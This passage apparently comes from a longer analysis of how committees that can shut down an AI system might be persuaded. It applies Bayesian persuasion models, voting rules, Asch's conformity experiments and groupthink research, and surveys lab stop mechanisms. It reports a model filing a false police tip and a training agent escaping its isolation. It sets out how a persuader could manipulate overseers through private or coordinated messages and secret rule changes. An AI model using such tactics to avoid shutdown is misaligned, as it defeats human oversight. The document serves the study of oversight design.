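Unlike the jury models, another group of models includes an interested party who tries to influence the decision. Economists call this party a lobbyist, a sender or an expert. It chooses what kind of test to run and must publish the result. It cannot lie, but it can choose a test that is easy to pass. The members know what it wants and draw the correct conclusions from the result.

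Suppose two members think that a policy has a 50% chance of being good. One will approve it if she is at least 80% sure, the other if she is at least 60% sure. To satisfy the first, the lobbyist can choose a test that every good policy passes and a quarter of bad ones also pass. A pass makes the policy exactly 80% likely to be good. To satisfy the second, he can use a much easier test, which two-thirds of bad policies also pass. The more demanding member gets better evidence because the lobbyist needs her approval.

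One argument for unanimity is that it gives the most demanding member a veto. Akkar (2025) explains in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* that two earlier papers found that members with similar aims prefer unanimity to any other threshold if the interested party supplies all the information. By contrast, research on committees without a lobbyist found that high thresholds often discourage members from making the effort to investigate for themselves.

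In Akkar's model, a lobbyist runs a public test at no cost to himself, each member can then privately pay to find out more, and they all vote at once. The members agree that good policies should pass and bad ones should not, but differ in how sure they need to be. The best voting rule is a dictatorship of the most demanding member, the one who would insist on the most certainty if she were deciding alone. It passes good policies and blocks bad ones at least as well as any other voting rule, and costs the members no more.

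In the proof, the dictator could investigate for herself, so the lobbyist gives her enough evidence to make that unnecessary, and he makes sure that good policies always pass. Evidence that satisfies her would also satisfy any other committee, so he can get approval at least as often under any other rule. Since good policies always pass under the dictator, any additional approvals must be of bad ones.

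The result depends on the lobbyist being free to choose any test. Akkar gives an example in which the lobbyist has only two tests to choose from, and the same two members do not find it worthwhile to investigate for themselves. With the demanding member in charge, the committee passes 80% of good policies and blocks 80% of bad ones. With the other in charge, it passes every good policy but blocks only a third of the bad ones, so neither dictator is better on both counts. The theorem also assumes that members settle into the pattern of behaviour the lobbyist likes best, in which nobody investigates further after a favourable test. Members might investigate further if they expected their colleagues to.

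Requiring more than one member's approval to keep an AI system running helps because real members can misread the evidence, be bribed or be threatened. Akkar's dictator can't fail in any of these ways, so her case doesn't show that one strict person should decide. Unanimity also gives the most demanding member a veto, and the organization doesn't have to know in advance who that is.

*Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* (Ghosh, Postl and Roy, 2017) finds that, in the paper's model, a committee that decides by majority vote never gains from having more than five members, and often one is enough. The members all want the same thing, each has a free private clue, and they vote without discussion. An expert who always prefers one option commits in advance to a way of describing the facts, and his descriptions are true but can be vague.

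An example with invented numbers illustrates their model. Suppose a proposal is good 40% of the time and each member's clue is right 80% of the time. Without the expert, a single member decides correctly 80% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. The expert recommends every good proposal and enough bad ones that his recommendations are right 80% of the time. His recommendation is then exactly as reliable as a member's own clue, so a member with a contrary clue is undecided and is assumed to go along with him. Everybody votes as he recommends, and a committee of any size is right 90% of the time, which is better than a single member does without him but worse than seven do.

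Seven clues against the recommendation would together be an excellent reason to reject it, but nobody combines them. A member's vote changes the outcome only if the other six are evenly split, and then she has only the recommendation and her own clue to guide her.

The extra members in a committee of three or five can still be useful because they change what the expert does. If there are few members, his best option may be to let them rely on their own unreliable clues in doubtful cases. A majority of five is too accurate for this to benefit him, so he chooses a message that serves the members better. Ghosh and colleagues find that a committee of seven or more would always decide better without him.

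Both models assume that the persuader cannot fabricate evidence and that everybody knows its motive. These assumptions favor the committee and might not hold for an AI system. Even so, adding members to a majority vote soon stops helping once the persuader adapts to them.

### Who may stop an AI system today

Some recent rules and proposals for AI systems make stopping easier than continuing. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed treating advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of his principles, someone with the right authority could halt a model at any time, even before it had finished its work. He also proposed that no model should check its own work and that audits should not depend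 on the model under review. The proposal followed a series of incidents that Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) recounts, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

If any one of several people can stop a model, a persuader has to win over all of them, as in the top row of the table. But an organization could satisfy Nadella's principle by giving the power to a single person, and then persuading that person would be enough. The protection comes from having several people who can each stop the model alone and who are all watching it.

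OpenAI's research systems also stop by default in some circumstances. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a research job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. No human has to agree to this stop, so a persuader has nobody to talk out of it.

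The 35 seconds begin only once somebody decides to intervene, and deciding can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. A persuader would have its best opportunity during such an interval, while people are still working out whether anything is wrong.

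OpenAI has proposed a rule close to unanimity for training runs. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, can continue. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice-president of research, then review the safety argument, and that each of them can veto the run. A colleague who did not help write the argument must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

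With three vetoes, the strong case in the running example would get through 73% of the time, compared with 59% with five. The automatic pause helps when people aren't paying attention, but one person who has been persuaded that an alert is harmless can presumably acknowledge it and prevent the pause.

The guidelines differ from the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that preceded them, in which an advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A persuader who had won over the leadership would not also need to win over the advisory group. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay about an earlier version, objected that the framework treated decisions to proceed and to halt alike, and proposed that all four groups involved should have to approve a risky deployment, or further development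 beyond a checkpoint.

A less obvious drawback of vetoes is that they can change who gets the job. A company may be reluctant to give its most sceptical expert a veto, and may choose somebody more accommodating. If so, it might do better with a sceptic who can only advise. We can't tell from the table, which assumes the same members under every rule.

A committee that can stop a system also needs a rule for restarting it. Suppose any one of five people can stop the system, but any one of them can also switch it back on. A persuader who has failed to prevent the stop then needs to win over only one member, as in the bottom row of the table. If all five had to approve a restart, the persuader would need to win over all of them, as in the top row.

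## One message for all members, or a different message for each

So far every member of the committee has heard the same case. An AI system that talks to the members separately could tell each one something different. Economists distinguish a *public message*, which all members receive, from a *private message*, which only one member receives. Private messages usually work better for a persuader who needs only a majority, but they have no advantage over a public message when the persuader needs every member.

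### A judge who knows the rule

The lobbyist described above, who chooses an easy test and must publish the result, comes from a branch of economics called Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants a conviction either way. Before learning the truth, the prosecutor commits to a rule, which the judge knows, for what he will report if the defendant is guilty and what he will report if not. In practice, he could do this by choosing which forensic tests to order and disclosing every result.

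The judge would ignore the prosecutor if he always reported guilt, and he would win a conviction 30% of the time if he were always honest. He does best by reporting guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant he reports as guilty is then as likely to be innocent as guilty, and the model assumes that the judge convicts at even odds. The prosecutor wins 60% of his cases, and half the people convicted are innocent.

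The judge is right 70% of the time if she follows the reports, and she would be right just as often if she acquitted everybody. The prosecutor has arranged the investigation so that he gets all the benefit from it, even though she has not reasoned badly.

### Private messages against a majority

*Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) applies this idea to a social media platform that wants to swing a vote. Voters choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be the better option. Each voter has a clue that is right 55% of the time. The platform wants A to win whichever is better. For a shutdown committee, A would be keeping the system running and B switching it off.

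If A is better, the platform sends every voter the message "A is better". If B is better, it sends each voter "A is better" with a 70% chance and "B is better" with a 30% chance, drawing separately for each. The voters know all this. Anyone who receives "B is better" can be certain it is true, since the platform sends that message only when B is better.

A voter who receives "A is better" has to combine it with her own clue. If the clue also favors A, she started out 55% sure of A, and Bayes' rule gives

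**(0.55 × 1) / (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.7) ≈ 64%**

If her clue favors B, she started out only 45% sure of A, and the result is

**(0.45 × 1) / (0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.7) ≈ 54%**

Both figures are above one half, so she votes for A whatever her clue was.

When B is better, a single voter is therefore right 30% of the time. In a large electorate, about 70% of voters then receive "A is better", so the majority is almost never right. If the platform sent nothing, a large group of these voters would nearly always be right, by Condorcet's theorem. Smaller groups are wrong less often. When B is better, a group of five voting by majority chooses A 84% of the time, and a group of 21 does so 97% of the time.

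Each voter has good reason to follow the message, because it raises her chance of being right from 55% to 65%, averaged over both options. But because all the voters follow it, their own clues no longer affect the result, and a large electorate's chance of being right falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

### The 71% limit

Better-informed voters are harder to manipulate. The platform can win over a voter whose clue favors B only if it doesn't send false "A is better" messages too often. If clues are right 55% of the time, it can send them in up to 82% of the cases where B is better. If clues are right two-thirds of the time, the limit is 50%, which is only just enough for a majority.

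The platform can go a little further with a different rule. Suppose its messages are as accurate as the voters' own clues, whichever option is better. A voter whose clue and message disagree is then undecided, and in the model she votes for A. She votes for B only if both favor it. If clues and messages are each right with probability *q*, the share voting for B when B is better is *q*². This is a majority once *q* exceeds √2/2, or about 71%. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that above this accuracy, a platform that uses one rule for everybody and draws the messages separately cannot overturn the majority with any rule of the kind they study.

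Some of the rules that work look like bias against A. In one example, the platform sends "B is better" in 47% of the cases where A is better, but sends "A is better" in only 43% of the cases where B is better. A still wins every time in a large electorate of voters who are right 55% of the time. An auditor who counted false messages in each direction could conclude that the platform was fair, or even favored B. The platform needs its "A is better" message to be strong enough to convert voters who lean towards B, and its "B is better" message to be too weak to convert voters who lean towards A. To make the second message weak, it has to send it often. Once voters are right more than two-thirds of the time, no rule that leans towards A works.

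Knowing more about the voters also helps the platform. If it can see each voter's clue, it can send messages only to those who don't already lean towards A. The limit then rises from 71% to 75%.

Knowing only which voters are well informed can be enough for the platform to control the result. Suppose that everyone in a large electorate is right 70% of the time, and that the platform can only just control the result. By the formulas of Gradwohl and colleagues, if 30% of these voters were instead right only 60% of the time, the platform could no longer control the result with one rule for everybody, because a message that suits one group works badly on the other. It would regain control if it could tell the two groups apart and use a separate rule for each.

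The 71% limit applies to very large electorates, so it is little reassurance for a committee. Without a persuader, five members who are each right 80% of the time would wrongly choose A by majority 6% of the time. With private messages from the persuader that are as accurate as their own clues, that would rise to 25%.

Above the limit, a platform facing a large electorate does better with a public message. If voters are right 80% of the time, separately drawn private messages achieve nothing. But in a quarter of the cases where B is better, the platform can send everybody the same false message that A is better, and it will win the vote. A public message always improves the persuader's chances at least slightly, though it never guarantees victory.

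### When every member has a veto

Now suppose all five members of a committee must approve A. When B is better in the original example, all five receive the misleading message "A is better" 17% of the time (0.7⁵) if their messages are drawn separately, and 70% of the time if they share a single message.

A persuader that needs four of the five members and can coordinate private messages can also pick four at random, send them "A is better" and send the fifth "B is better". It can do this on 87.5% of the occasions when B is better, and each member will still receive the false message on only 70% of those occasions, so the message is as convincing as before. The table gives the persuader's chance of success when B is better.

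| Members the persuader must win | Separately drawn messages | One shared message | Coordinated private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 70% | 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 70% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 52.8% | 70% | 87.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | 70% | 70% |

Coordinated messages are never worse for the persuader than a shared one, because a persuader who coordinates can still send everyone the same message. When five members each have a veto, sending the same message to all of them is the best the persuader can do. An AI system whose answers varied at random between conversations would be much less dangerous to such a committee than one whose answers were consistent.

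### One honest economist and one partisan

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) compares these methods in one example. A government wants a committee of three to approve a ban on cars on certain days, which takes two votes. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance the ban would be beneficial, and members vote for it if they come to think the chance is at least 50%. Honest research would get the ban approved 30% of the time. The best public message raises this to 60%, as with the prosecutor, and private messages drawn separately for each member raise it to 58%.

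With coordinated private messages, the government succeeds 75% of the time. It hires an honest economist, who reports the truth to one member chosen at random, and a partisan one, who reports to the other two. The partisan recommends every beneficial ban and nine out of 14 harmful ones. No member knows which economist wrote her report. Because a third of the reports are honest, the government can mislead the other two members more often while keeping a favorable report just credible enough to follow. The honest report can lose the government one vote, but the other two are enough.

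Kerman and colleagues prove a formula for committees whose members all need to be at least 50% sure that a proposal is good before they approve it. If approval takes *k* of *n* votes, the best private messages succeed with a probability of (*n* + *k*)/*k* times the initial chance that the proposal is good, up to 100%. For a committee of five and an initial chance of 30%, private messages succeed 80% of the time if three members must approve, 67.5% if four must, and 60% if all five must. A public message succeeds 60% of the time under all three rules.

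Kerman and Tenev's *Information design for weighted voting* (2024) extends this to voters with unequal numbers of votes. They prove that if members vote for what they believe, a public message is the persuader's best choice if and only if some member has a veto. On the United Nations Security Council, five countries can veto a substantive resolution but not a procedural one. A lobbyist would therefore gain nothing by sending members different messages before a substantive vote, but could gain by doing so before a procedural one.

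One of their examples is a company whose chief executive wants shareholders to approve an acquisition. The shareholders initially see a one-in-three chance that it would be profitable. Approval takes four votes out of seven, and the shareholders hold 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The best private messages win approval 92% of the time. If one of the small shareholders sells to another, making the holdings 3, 2, 1 and 1, the approval rate falls to 89%. If that shareholder sells to the largest one instead, making the holdings 4, 1, 1 and 1, nothing can pass without the largest shareholder, and the rate falls to 67%, the same as for a public message.

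Spreading votes more evenly can therefore make a group easier to persuade, but it does not always do so. The executive's chance of success is lower, at 83%, with holdings of 2, 2, 2 and 1 than with the less equal 3, 2, 1 and 1. The last shareholder's single vote can no longer change the result, so one fewer person's vote is useful to the executive.

### Members who need different amounts of proof

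Members who want the same outcome may still differ in how sure they need to be before approving a proposal. *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) shows how a persuader can exploit this. Suppose three members decide by majority on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad. The first will approve if she is 60% sure it is good, the second if she is 75% sure and the third if she is 80% sure.

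With public messages, the persuader tries to convince the second member, since whatever convinces her will also convince the first. Good proposals always pass, and so do a third of bad ones. This leaves the first member 75% sure when 60% would have been enough, and the persuader would like to use that extra confidence to convince someone else.

Private messages let the persuader win over different pairs of members on different occasions. Under the persuader's best rule, if the proposal is good, it wins over the first and second members 64% of the time and the second and third members 36% of the time. If the proposal is bad, it wins over the first and second members 33% of the time, the first and third 9% of the time, and nobody otherwise. Bad proposals now pass 42% of the time. A member who receives a favorable message does not know which colleague also received one, and she is just sure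 enough that the proposal is good to vote for it. Chan and colleagues find that in larger groups, too, the persuader tries to persuade more members than it needs and wins with different, overlapping coalitions.

A persuader can also divide members with a public message if their interests differ. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) gives an example with three voters and a candidate who holds one of three equally likely positions. Each voter would gain 1 from a different position and lose 1 from the other two, while every voter would lose 1/4 under the rival candidate. With no further information, each voter expects to lose 1/3 under the first candidate, so they all prefer the rival.

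The persuader then truthfully announces one position that the candidate does not hold. The voter who wanted that position would be sure to lose if the candidate won, and so votes for the rival. The other two now have an even chance of gaining or losing, which is better than losing a quarter for certain, so the candidate wins two to one. This works whatever the candidate's real position is. Although every announcement is public and true, each voter does worse on average than if the persuader had said nothing. A committee of department heads could be vulnerable to this if each cares mainly about how an AI system affects their own department.

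In *Persuading voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) analyse public persuasion in general. They find that whenever a proposal can pass without unanimous consent, a politician can exploit voters' differences by designing a test whose possible results appeal to different winning coalitions. Under simple majority rule, this can leave most voters worse off. They also give conditions under which most voters would prefer a higher threshold or unanimity.

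### Who gains from unanimity

In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) study a group whose members must all approve a project. Each member may care about a different aspect of it, as regulators with separate responsibilities do. Some members would lose more than others from a bad project, so they need stronger evidence to approve it.

If the persuader can base each member's evidence on every aspect of the project, it gives the strictest members just enough to leave them indifferent between approving and rejecting. More lenient members may gain, because satisfying a strict colleague takes better evidence than persuading a lenient member alone. If the aspects are always either all good or all bad, the persuader succeeds exactly as often as it would against the strictest member alone.

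If each member's evidence can instead concern only her own aspect, the persuader may do best to tell the strictest member the whole truth about hers. In an example with three members, she never receives a recommendation to approve when her aspect is bad, while the other two receive one 61% and 64% of the time when theirs are bad. Her approval is reliable enough to reassure the other two, so they accept weaker evidence. This can happen only if there are at least three members and their aspects are related, but not too closely.

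Members in this model vote as if everyone else had already approved, so under unanimity it makes no difference whether messages are public or private. The order in which the persuader approaches members does not matter either, although with real people it might start a *persuasion cascade*, in which one member's approval becomes the reason for another's.

The figures of 17% and 70% given above for five members with vetoes do not contradict this, because they assume that members vote for what they believe and that the persuader does not change its rule. If members vote strategically instead, each assumes that the other four have also received "A is better", which makes the message more convincing. The persuader can then send a false "A is better" to each member 93% of the time instead of 70%, so separately drawn messages mislead all five 70% of the time, as a shared message does.

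### If the persuader can break its rule

Most of these models assume that the persuader commits to a rule. Castiglioni and colleagues note that a persuader may keep to its rule to protect its reputation. On a social media platform, the algorithm that selects messages can serve as the commitment. Training might similarly commit an AI system to a rule, but only if the system behaves the same when its shutdown is at stake. A system that expects to be shut down permanently also has little reason to protect its reputation.

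The committee benefits if the persuader can break its rule and members know it. Suppose the platform in the voting example sometimes follows its rule and otherwise sends everyone "A is better" regardless. Voters who lean towards B will still follow the message if the platform breaks its rule no more than about 39% of the time. Above that rate, they return to their own clues, and a large majority is right again. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this kind of partial commitment. In its main example, a central bank sometimes follows its official reporting rule and sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader wants, and the firm reading the report cannot tell which.

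A persuader with no power to commit may still be dangerous. Jeong (2017), in *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers*, models an expert who can say anything and whose bias the voters know. Her message can still lead them to ignore their own information and vote as she wishes.

The committee is in much greater danger if members trust a rule that the persuader no longer follows. If the platform secretly switched to sending "A is better" every time, voters who still trusted the old rule would follow the message, and A would win every vote, even under unanimity. The same could happen to a shutdown committee that judged a system's honesty by its answers to routine questions.

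Secrecy can also harm the members if each can see only the rule that applies to her own messages, a case Bardhi and Guo consider. The persuader can then no longer be relied on to tell the strictest member the whole truth, because it would gain by sending her a few false recommendations that the other members would not know about.

### If members ask when their vote matters

Gradwohl and colleagues assume sincere voting because one vote almost never decides a large election. This reasoning is weaker for a committee of three or five, whose members may well consider when their own vote would matter.

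Doing so defeats the scheme with the two economists. If the car ban is beneficial, all three members receive a favorable report, and no single vote matters. If it is harmful, at most two members receive one, and if two do, both of their votes are needed. A member with a favorable report can therefore change the outcome only when the ban is harmful, so she should vote against it. Kerman and colleagues then look for the best messages for persuading both a member who votes for what she believes and one who reasons in this way. The government has to win over one more member than the vote requires, so that nobody's vote is decisive. In the committee of three, it has to win over everybody, which lowers its chance of success from 75% to 60%. For a committee of five that decides by majority, the chance falls from 80% to 67.5%.

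But members who think only about when their vote matters can be very easy to manipulate. Bardhi and Guo show that if a proposal can pass without unanimous consent, a persuader who can base each recommendation on every aspect of the project can get it approved almost every time. The persuader nearly always recommends approval to everyone, whether or not the project is good. Very occasionally, the persuader recommends approval to exactly the number of members required, mostly when the project is good. A member who is advised to approve reasons that her vote can matter only on one of these rare occasions, when the project is probably good, so she approves.

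A member who asked only whether she believed the project was good would refuse, because a recommendation that nearly everyone receives nearly every time is almost worthless as evidence. Chan and colleagues rule this trick out by assuming that persuading more members takes stronger evidence. They note that without this assumption, the persuader's chance of success could get arbitrarily close to 100%.

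Voting strategically instead of sincerely protects members from a persuader who makes their votes decisive only when they are wrong, but it exposes them to one who makes their votes decisive only when they are right. It seems safest for a member to approve only if the evidence convinces her that the system is safe and would still convince her if she knew that her vote would decide the matter.

### If members compare their messages

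Private messages lose much of their power if members show them to one another. In the example with three members who needed different amounts of proof, the persuader wins over the first and third members together only when the proposal is bad. If those two learned that they were the ones persuaded, they would know to reject the proposal. Chan and colleagues conclude that if all members could freely share what they received, private messages would work no better than public ones.

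In the original voting example, a single "B is better" message proves that B is better. When B is better and the persuader draws messages separately for each member of a five-person committee, at least one member receives that proof 83% of the time. If members share it, the persuader's chance of misleading the majority falls from 84% to 17%.

But members who can talk may not tell each other everything. Bardhi and Guo note that their model also has an equilibrium in which members' remarks convey no information and everyone votes on their own message. If members would agree once they had all the evidence, the model has another equilibrium in which they share it truthfully. The theory does not determine which equilibrium a real committee would follow.

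An organization could avoid depending on its members' candor by giving every member a record of everything the system tells any of them. The persuader would then have to use a single public message, which in the example misleads all five members 70% of the time when B is better.

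## Conformity and groupthink: how persuaded members move the rest

One member's approval can start a persuasion cascade, even among people who reason well and share a record of everything the persuader says. If that approval convinces the rest, the persuader needs to persuade only one person.

### A cascade among sensible people

*Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who wants a group to approve a project. Each member will gain or lose from the project but doesn't know which. The sponsor can give a member a report that would tell her, but studying it takes effort. She can reject the project, approve it without reading the report, or study the report and approve only if it shows she would gain.

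Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good project gains a member 10, a bad one loses her 10, and studying the report takes effort equivalent to losing 2. Without a report, she approves if she thinks the project is at least 50% likely to be good. If she has one, she studies it only when she puts that chance between 20% and 80%. Below 20%, the expected gain is too small to justify the effort, and above 80% she is confident enough to approve without reading it. Caillaud and Tirole call people below this range hard-core opponents and people above it champions. A member at 60% would like to see the report but will approve without it, so the sponsor doesn't offer it.

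Suppose two members must both approve a project. The first has a 30% chance of gaining from it and the second an 18% chance, and any project that benefits the second also benefits the first. If the second member were deciding alone, she would reject the project without opening the report.

The sponsor gives the report to the first member, who finds it worth studying and approves the project if she would gain from it. The second member knows this. Out of 100 such projects, 30 would benefit the first member and 18 would benefit both, so the first member's approval raises the second's chance of gaining from 18% to 60%. The second member therefore approves without reading the report, and 30 of the 100 projects pass. Twelve of those harm her, but she gains from the other 18, so following her colleague is a sensible policy.

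The cascade depends on the members having related interests. If their gains were unrelated, the second member would learn nothing from the first member's approval, so both would have to study the report. Only 5.4% of projects would suit both, so the first reader would not find studying it worth her effort, and the project would never pass. Caillaud and Tirole find that, if each member's chance of gaining is held fixed, a sponsor does at least as well when the members' interests are more closely aligned.

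The first member persuaded must also be credible to the rest. The persuader's keenest supporter would approve a proposal without checking it, so her approval gives the other members no evidence that it is sound. A persuader may therefore do better to start with a moderate sceptic.

### When a second veto helps the sponsor

Caillaud and Tirole show that giving another member a veto can make the persuader's task easier. In all the earlier calculations, it made the task harder or left it unchanged.

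Suppose an organization picks its decision-makers at random from a staff in which half the people have a 30% chance of gaining from a project and half have an 18% chance. Only those at 30% are willing to read the sponsor's report. A single decision-maker is equally likely to be of either type, so the project passes 15% of the time (half of 30%). If two people must both approve, at least one of them is willing to read the report 75% of the time. The other then follows her without checking anything herself (assuming that two people at 30% would also trust each other), so the project passes 22.5% of the time. The project passes more often with a second veto because the sponsor has another chance to find a willing reader.

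In larger groups, the sponsor has to choose whose approval to seek first. For example, five members might have a 70%, 45%, 40%, 30% and 24% chance of gaining from a project, and if one member gains, so does everyone with a higher chance. If all five must approve, the sponsor has to raise the least favorable member's estimate of her own chance to 50%. Approval from the most favorable member would raise it only to 34% (24/70), but approval from the second would raise it to 53% (24/45). The sponsor therefore gives the report to the second member and succeeds 45% of the time. Giving it to the least favorable member would work only 24% of the time.

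If three approvals are enough, only the third member has to reach 50%. The most favorable member's approval raises her to 57%, so the sponsor can start there and succeed 70% of the time. (For majority votes, this result assumes that members can see who has studied the report.)

The sponsor can do better still by keeping members unsure whether anyone has checked. Suppose two members each have a 40% chance of gaining from the project, which rises to 80% if the other would gain. If the sponsor openly gives one of them the report, the project passes 40% of the time. The sponsor can instead secretly give the report to the first member 31% of the time, to the second 31% of the time, and to neither the rest of the time. A member without a report approves because she thinks it just likely enough that her colleague has one. The project now passes 62.5% of the time, and in more than half of those cases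 neither member has seen the report. Caillaud and Tirole note that this scheme fails if the members tell each other that they were asked to approve without a report.

These examples may make the committee look more reliable than it would be in a shutdown decision, because the member who studies the report always learns the truth about her own interests. If a persuader can mislead that member, her colleagues will adopt her error for the same good reasons they have to follow her when she is right.

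### Asch's lines

People also follow each other when they have excellent evidence that the others are wrong. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) tested 123 male college students, each in a group of students who were secretly following instructions. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line, and the real participant spoke next to last. The wrong lines differed from the standard by at least three-quarters of an inch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, all the others gave the same wrong answer.

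The participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those 12 rounds, while people who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the participants never gave in, and roughly another quarter gave in on eight or more rounds. The pressure was mild, because the others had instructions not to argue or even look surprised.

In a 1955 account of these and related experiments, Asch reported that a single opponent had little effect on a subject's answers. Subjects erred 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities added little. A persuader relying on this kind of pressure would need about three allies to get most of the effect.

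Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person gave correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell when the dissenter was wrong. The error rate dropped to 9% when the dissenter chose a worse line than the majority did, but errors fell by only about a third when the dissenter's wrong answer was closer to correct than the majority's.

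Participants gave in to the majority more often after losing a partner who had agreed with them. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and participants immediately gave in about as often as if they had never had a partner. Errors rose less if he left the room instead, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

These rates give a rough idea of how much a second doubter helps. A lone doubter gives in about 37% of the time. With two doubters, one gives in about 9% of the time, and the other, now alone, then gives in about 37% of the time, so both give in only about 3% of the time. A committee's decision differs in many ways from judging the length of a line aloud, so the contrast between one doubter and two is more informative than the exact figures.

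Asch interviewed every participant afterwards. Some who went along had decided that they must be wrong, and others did not want to spoil his results. Many suspected that the rest of the group were following the first speaker, or that an optical illusion had fooled them all. They gave in even though they had correctly seen that several matching answers might count as only one piece of evidence.

### What later experiments found

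*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Paying participants for correct answers lowered it to 25%. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, 38% of answers conformed. The paper also cites a review of 44 close replications that found an average error rate of 25%.

The effect is stronger in some settings than in others. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* mentions a 1980 British replication that found almost no conformity, so Asch's results may partly reflect American culture in the 1950s.

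Higher stakes can make people conform more. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which Robert Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify men they had seen, after two others had given the same wrong answer. A reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Someone who badly wants to be right but can't tell what is right has more reason to look to others. Members of a shutdown committee may often be in that position.

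Accounts of Asch's work often leave out how much people resisted. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes this selective emphasis, since about two-thirds of the answers were independent. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports on a survey of 20 textbooks in which 16 mentioned the 75% of participants who gave in at least once and none mentioned the 95% who defied the majority at least once. The 95% figure is encouraging for a committee that must be unanimous, because one refusal is enough to block a decision. Occasional resistance helps much less if the persuader needs only a majority.

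### Janis and the groups that went wrong

In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis proposed that close-knit groups can become so eager to agree that they stop examining their options realistically. He called this groupthink. His main examples were American government decisions that ended badly: the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He later added the Watergate cover-up. He contrasted these with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, in which he thought advisers had deliberated well.

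Janis believed that groupthink was most likely in a cohesive group that was cut off from outside experts, had a leader who pushed a favored option, and had no orderly procedure for weighing alternatives. He later added similar backgrounds, high stress and low self-esteem to these conditions. He also listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who speaks up, and mistake silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information.

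Groupthink theory became famous much faster than researchers tested it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found hundreds of publications that cited it but only tens that reported evidence. Many of those were case studies. Case studies of fiascos are a weak test because a researcher who knows that a decision failed can usually find signs of complacency in the record, and good decisions may have had the same signs.

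In the most ambitious historical test that Esser describes, Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992 compared ten decisions using a standard set of descriptions of group behaviour. They agreed with Janis about which of his original seven cases showed groupthink. Poor structure and procedure were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, and through it to the symptoms of groupthink and to bad decision-making. But neither cohesiveness, which Janis had put at the centre of his theory, nor a stressful situation had such a link.

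Other work that Esser reviews fits this pattern. Clark McCauley reanalyzed Janis's cases and found that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation, a leader who promoted one option, and similarity among members. A study of 19 international crises found that outcomes for the United States were worse when the decision process had more faults. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean met five of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms of it, and the researchers attributed this mostly to the jury's methodical procedure.

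Laboratory results have been mixed. Groups whose leaders promoted an option discussed fewer facts and decided sooner, but choosing members who were prone to conform made no clear difference. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues noted in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that earlier experiments had given groupthink theory only weak support. In their own experiments, cohesive groups made poor decisions when members' self-esteem was threatened, so cohesion may matter under some conditions.

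Baron, who worked on the eyewitness experiment, argued in 2005 that the symptoms of groupthink are real but much more common than Janis thought. In his view, self-censorship, a false sense of consensus and contempt for outsiders occur in ordinary groups that face no crisis and are not especially close. He thought it was enough for members to identify with the group, sense which view it favors, and doubt their own judgment.

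If Baron is right, a committee can't protect itself just by choosing members who are calm and not too friendly. The causes of groupthink with better evidence behind them are easier to change, since an organization can give its committee an orderly procedure and outside sources of information. A committee that learns about an AI system mainly from that system is isolated in much the sense Janis meant.

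McCauley also found that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, some advisers went along in public while disagreeing in private. In the other groupthink cases, members had come to share the group's view. A secret ballot might have let the private doubters vote as they believed, but it would not have changed the votes of members who had come to agree.

### Agreement among machines

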